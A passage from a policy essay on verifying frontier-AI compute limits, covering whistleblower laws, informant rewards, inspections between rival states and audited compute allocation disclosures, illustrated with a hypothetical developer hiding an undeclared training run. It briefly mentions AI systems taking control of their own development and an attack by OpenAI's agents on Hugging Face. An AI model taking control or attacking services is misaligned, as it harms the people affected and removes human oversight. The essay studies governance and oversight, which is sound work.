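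SB 53 does more for reporting inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously, send them monthly updates, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary. Employers must also remind staff of their rights each year. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticises the law but praises these parts. Northmoor's directors would find it hard to claim they had not been told about B after receiving a quarterly summary that covered it.

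### New York and Congress

New York and Illinois have since also passed laws on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold as California's law and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower section, so employees would rely on the state's general labour law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that most states protect only people who report legal violations, and name New York as the exception. New York also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public.

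Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply a similar standard to AI employees across the country. They could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security without identifying a law the company had broken. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The draft Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower rules. All three were still proposals in August 2026.

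Even Grassley's bill would give Clara limited help with B. The United States has had no federal compute threshold since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, so an undeclared run does not break a federal reporting rule. She would have to argue that the model was dangerous, which its training compute alone does not show.

American lawmakers have also proposed paying people who report illegal chip exports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. A $100 million fine would bring the informant $10 million to $30 million. Smuggling on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case needs warehouse workers, drivers and people to make the replica servers, and that sum might tempt any of them. The reward would not apply if an American developer moved its own chips to an undeclared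 building within the United States.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Legal protection does little for employees who think they have signed away the right to speak. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, refused to sign even though he had nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

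After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

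A July 2024 complaint to the SEC was more relevant to checking declarations. The complainants alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy protected the right to make such disclosures. If the allegation was right, an employee who knew about a false report to the government could have believed she needed the company's permission to correct it.

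Some companies have since changed their rules. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic said in its October 2024 safety policy that it would not use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discouraged staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises are voluntary, but under the EU directive no agreement can take away the right to report a breach, and SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports.

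Employees may still doubt that they are allowed to speak. One anonymous insider told AIWI that a dedicated channel would be "extremely valuable" if staff could be sure they were allowed to use it.

Insiders may also doubt that they could prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show how hard it is for an outsider to tell whether a company has retaliated. If a similar dispute followed a protected report in the EU, the employer would have to prove that it had another justified reason for the dismissal.

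### What rewards have achieved in finance

The best-known reward programme is the SEC's, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information helps to obtain. Koivula and Koch report that it has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010. From the roughly $600 million that the SEC awarded in 2023, Baker and colleagues calculate that the underlying penalties were between $2 billion, if every award was 30 per cent, and $6 billion, if every award was 10 per cent.

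These totals do not show how much the SEC would have discovered anyway, so a comparison between industries is more informative. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, and 14 per cent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, and the study could not include frauds that nobody discovered, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

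The AI Office offers no rewards. If it paid 10 to 30 per cent of a fine, and Northmoor had an annual turnover of €2 billion, Clara would receive between €6 million and €18 million from the maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover. That is several times what Kokotajlo stood to lose. A reward of that size could change the decision of an engineer who holds shares in her employer and expects to work in a small industry for another 20 years.

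The SEC's programme also attracts reports from abroad. According to AIWI, about 20 per cent of the programme's rewards in 2021 went to people outside the United States. An EU reward might also attract American insiders, who see most of the largest training runs but have little protection if they report them to Brussels.

### False reports and trade secrets

Rewards also attract bad reports. The SEC received more than 18,000 tips in 2023 and paid 68 people. Many of the other tips may have been sincere, and most of the awards were for tips from earlier years, but a popular channel can still create a lot of work. The AI Office's three staff members could not handle that many tips, but they should receive far fewer, because few companies can train a model above 10^25 FLOP and relatively few people work on such runs.

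A report about compute is also easier to check than many others. Clara can give dates, a number of chips and the name of a job, and the AI Office can demand the records for those dates. A rival or an angry former employee who made up a run would have to invent figures that fit the company's real power bills and chip purchases. The directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports and to provide compensation for the damage those reports cause. Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only when someone else's evidence confirms the allegation.

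Paying a share of the fine might also encourage an employee to wait until a run is finished and the likely fine is larger. The AI Office would then lose any chance it had to act early. A fixed payment for reports made before the run ends might reduce the temptation to wait.

Developers worry more about their secrets. A report could reveal a model's design to officials, and through them to a competitor or a foreign spy. The directive forbids authorities from using trade secrets for anything beyond following up the report. To check a compute threshold, authorities need only the number of active parameters, the number of tokens, the chips and the dates, so Clara has no reason to send the model itself or its training data. Baker and colleagues would put such limits in writing, so that employees know in advance what they can disclose and an employer can object if they go further.

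A company can also respond by telling fewer people. Northmoor might give B a false name, divide the work into parts and let only a small group see the total. This would make a report less likely, but it would also slow the project, because engineers find it harder to fix problems when they don't know what they are building. The people who keep the chips running would still see them in use, and a cluster operator could report that a single job had occupied 20,000 of them for six weeks.

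### When the employer is a state

Most of these protections no longer apply if the developer answers to a government that wants to hide the run. The EU directive does not override rules on classified information. In an authoritarian state, an engineer could face prison rather than dismissal, and no local court would help her. Democracies also punish people who reveal military secrets. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs that led experts to raise their estimates of the country's arsenal. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

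Baker and colleagues assume that the state may be filming its engineers and controlling their computers, which would make even encrypted messages unsafe. In their scheme, two rival states agree that each side's employees will regularly visit an office that the other side guards. Every visit lasts the same time, so nobody can tell who reported something. Companies such as TSMC and Amazon's cloud division have about 100,000 employees each, so only those most likely to know about a violation would go.

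The host state might leave out the important people or send impostors. The verifier could look up the visitors' publications and test whether they know what someone in that job should know. An impostor could also reveal the deception in private.

A visitor can be useful without knowing about any violation. Suppose Northmoor's government has declared 12 days of training, and one of the cluster's operators remembers 72. The host state puts the relevant part of the declaration on a computer at the office, and the operator reads it while representatives of both sides stay out of view of the screen. She then tells the verifier whether it matches what she knows. The verifier never sees the declaration, but takes a hash of it to check that the operator saw the version the state submitted.

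The verifier could also interview employees who do not intend to reveal anything. People who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other about dates or who did what. The two states would agree beforehand on the permitted topics, to protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detectors could in theory make interviews more reliable, but they do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

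An agreement could offer money or asylum to encourage people to talk. Baker and colleagues doubt this would be enough if a government chose a small, loyal group and kept it isolated. But a state that also wanted to defeat sensors or chip-tracking would need more people, such as hardware specialists and staff willing to tamper with equipment. Each would be another possible witness, so employee reports would be more useful alongside technical checks than on their own.

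A rival state can also recruit sources without the host's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. In an agreement between the United States and China, for example, a third country might trust each of them to watch the other. But it would have to accept many of their claims without seeing the evidence, because an intelligence service with an informant inside a secret project will rarely publish it.

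## Verified compute allocation disclosures: auditing a company's whole compute budget

Clara discovered model B because one job had occupied all of Northmoor's chips for five weeks. An outside auditor with access to the same records could find that job without any employee risking their career. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040: Plan A*, proposed giving auditors that access. Under its plan for verified compute allocation disclosures, an AI company would account for all its compute, including experiments, inference and idle chips, and publish the share that went to each use.

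### The calls to slow down

The plan came out of a debate about the speed of AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In August the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out several options in response. One would require companies to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research.

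In September Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Anthropic, which he heads, also promised outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five elements:

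- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators who work inside the companies;
- a speed limit to prevent AI systems from taking over the development of their successors;
- slower development of the most advanced models.

Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Supporters of "pacing" do not agree on what it would involve. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". The AI Futures Project proposes limiting the share of compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to measure and check that share. In the version on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that, with a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027, AI systems would start rapidly improving one another a year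 later than they otherwise would. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and would use the time to put more durable rules in place.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a limit on single training runs would do less than a limit on a company's whole compute budget. While a large run waits for approval, the company's researchers can keep improving their algorithms with smaller experiments, and the run benefits from all those improvements when it starts. Lifland also argues that companies could evade almost any other restriction, such as a ban on using the newest models for research, by breaking it on chips that nobody monitors. An auditor therefore needs to know what all the company's chips are doing, whatever the rule is.

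### From a log to a published report

Dean and Larsen's plan begins with a database in which the company logs every job. For a research job, the log records the owner, the type of chip, the chip-hours, the dates, the code and the datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, the log records the customer's account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

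The company then converts its different chips to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand. "Capabilities R&D" covers any research and development that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. The table shows the plan's illustrative figures for a company before and after it moves compute away from this work.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
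|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with results later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking requests for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row counts towards capabilities, so their total share falls from 66 to 20 per cent.

The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of its method, its chip conversion rates and an estimate of the error. The report would also list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and describe perhaps 30 projects from the "other R&D" category. The company would pick these at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities work, the chance that the sample would include at least one such project is

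1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 per cent

Somebody would still have to recognise the project from a description that the company wrote.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute allocations in documents that carry penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial reports as soon as possible. A chief executive who is liable for the figures has a reason to make sure they are right, though executives might still lie or staff might deceive them.

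For a regulator enforcing a compute threshold, the log is more useful than the published shares. In the invented quarter, Northmoor spent 80 per cent of its chip-hours training A and B, and it could truthfully report that share as capabilities R&D without mentioning B. If the report also gave the size of the fleet, the regulator could calculate that this share was about 34.7 million chip-hours, of which the declared run used only 5.6 million. The log would then show which jobs used the rest. The links between jobs would also help an auditor add up all the compute that went into one model, including synthetic data and fine-tuning.

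### Visible compute and hidden compute

Lifland divides the auditor's task into two parts. The auditor has to confirm that the company used the compute she can see in the way it reported, and that it did not use any compute she can't see. These need separate evidence, because she could audit the log perfectly and still miss a building whose chips never appear in it, or count every chip without learning what the chips did. Baker and colleagues' scheme has the same two parts.

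Suppose that Northmoor has grown to 500,000 H100-equivalents, about half the capacity of the Abilene site, and has promised to keep capabilities R&D to 15 per cent. Over two weeks, its fleet has 168 million chip-hours. The log contains the following:

| Use | Million chip-hours | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 100.8 | 60% |
| Checking requests for misuse | 8.4 | 5% |
| Capabilities R&D | 25.2 | 15% |
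| Other R&D | 13.4 | 8% |
| Idle | 10.1 | 6% |
| **Total in the log** | **157.9** | **94%** |
| **Missing** | **10.1** | **6%** |

The missing hours are equivalent to 30,000 chips working without a break. At the realistic speed assumed for Northmoor before, they could perform

30,000 chips × 14 × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is one and a half times the EU threshold. If the same gap appeared in seven consecutive reports, the missing compute would total about 10^26 FLOP, the US threshold.

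Crashed jobs or faulty logging could explain a gap like this, but the auditor can see it and ask about it. If Northmoor had recorded the 10.1 million hours as customer service or idle time, the total would have been 100 per cent and she would have had no gap to ask about. Idle time needs as much checking as any other category, since a false entry there could hide as large a run. Technical methods for compute accounting, such as measurements on the chips and repeated samples of work, could help test these entries.

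The total would also be 100 per cent if Northmoor had used 30,000 rented chips and left them out of the inventory. Some developers rent most of the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, so there is plenty of compute elsewhere. An auditor would have to compare the inventory with chip sales and cloud companies' bills.

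She could also check Northmoor's spending. At $2 per chip-hour, 30,000 chips cost more than $500 million a year, which Northmoor's accountants would have to record somewhere. Some of the necessary figures are already public. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic reported spending $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so these figures are more credible than they would be in a blog post. But spending records would not reveal work that a partner did for Northmoor without sending a bill. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state that the company has not moved capabilities work outside its own fleet or miscategorized it.

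### An error of 6 per cent

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their plan could verify a slowdown. Companies that only have to disclose their compute have little to gain by lying. Once a cap limits their research, they have a strong reason to find loopholes, and may be able to do so without lying outright. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under a cap.

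This figure comes from their analysis of a system that nobody has built, so it is closer to a design goal than a measured accuracy. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they write that they are not very confident in any particular detail. Lifland says he has medium confidence in the case for disclosures.

If the 6 per cent is a share of all the company's compute, it may be good enough for a slowdown. A company with a 15 per cent cap could be using 21 per cent, which is two-fifths more than it should. In the plan's example, capabilities work would fall from 66 per cent of the fleet to 26 per cent instead of 20. A company that cheated would gain an advantage over honest rivals, but most of the reduction would remain.

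The same error is far too large for enforcing a compute threshold at the biggest companies. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If all of that had paid for H100s at $2 an hour, it would have bought about 5 billion chip-hours. Six per cent of them could perform

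300 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP

That is more than four runs at the American threshold in three months. Runs of that size can also produce very advanced models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic that its models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP and in many cases "considerably less". A commenter replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, and that the largest may have used more. backslashN worries that agreements based on monitoring large clusters may soon miss dangerous work on smaller ones.

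### Who would audit, and who would pay

Anthropic has already published part of what the plan asks for. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its compute. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 per cent of its AI research compute went to safety work and about 12 per cent to research carried out by AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley's (2026) *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. These shares cover only one week and only the research budget, and they can't be converted into chip-hours without the total.

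Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures from inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. An evaluator with that access could audit a compute log but might not be free to publish all the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep other developers from getting information that could speed up their work. METR had secured the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A compute auditor would need at least the same right, because otherwise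 readers could not tell how well supported a "verified" label was.

An auditor's independence also depends on who pays it. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but an auditor who can lose a client has a reason to be lenient. A public body could collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself, so that no company could choose a lenient one.

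*Verifying The Stack* (2026), from the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, proposes making third-party oversight a permanent part of rules on where companies may deploy American AI. The paper discloses that the firm has an interest in the idea, because it helped build a similar system for the Emirati company G42. It leaves open how to accredit the overseers, control their conflicts of interest and decide who is liable for mistakes, and whether anybody should trust the oversight would largely depend on the answers.

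California's legislature has begun to address accreditation. In August 2026 it passed SB 813, which would have a state agency certify independent organisations to test the most advanced models by 1 January 2028. Testing a model and auditing a company's compute require different skills, so California would need separate standards for compute auditors. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap would also start a year before that deadline, so any audits in 2027 would have to rely on organisations that the state had not yet certified.

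### Cost, secrecy and competition

For the largest companies, the audit would be cheap. Even $10 million a year would be about 0.03 per cent of what Anthropic was spending on compute by late 2026. The cap on capabilities work would be a far greater burden, because it would delay new models and whatever benefits they bring. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether a company needs to cut capabilities research to do more safety work. In Gan's economic model, moving compute from customers to safety research early reduces an assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. The result depends on how much safety research Gan assumes extra compute can produce, but it suggests that audited shares could have uses other than enforcing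 a cap on capabilities work.

Secrecy is a harder objection to answer. Like Shavit's transcripts, the log would be valuable to a rival, and even the published shares could reveal when a company had started training a new model. A longer reporting interval would hide the timing better, but it would also delay the discovery of violations.

Companies and auditors will also disagree about the categories. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and a company near its cap would want to call such an experiment safety research. Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities work, which settles the classification but may discourage research that does both. In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project instead suggested requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company would then have little reason to disguise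 capabilities research as safety, because its competitors would benefit too. But it might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models.

Other proposals would avoid the categories by measuring the models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error that scaling laws describe. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its loss. And if a company reported only the loss of models it admitted to having, an auditor would still have to look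 for others.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the split between training and inference reveals little about whether a company or state is following more detailed rules. This is a strong argument against relying on the published shares, but a weaker one against the full plan, in which the auditor can examine individual jobs.

An agreement among companies could also conflict with antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors to limit what they produce. If the leading developers agreed to cut their research to 15 per cent, customers might argue that they had conspired to sell older models for longer. Regular reports would make it easier for each company to check that the others were keeping to the deal, and a cartel needs that kind of monitoring. A law that imposed the cap would greatly reduce this risk. Without one, a company would be safer disclosing its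 figures and setting its limits on its own.

Critics could call a legal cap regulatory capture, meaning that large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation before. A percentage cap gives the accusation some substance, because a smaller developer could no longer catch up by devoting most of its chips to research. Under a 15% cap, a developer with a million chips could use 150,000 for capabilities R&D, while a challenger with 100,000 could use only 15,000. Exempting smaller developers would let them compete, but a large company might then have an incentive to move work to one of them, so the auditor would have to monitor those companies too.
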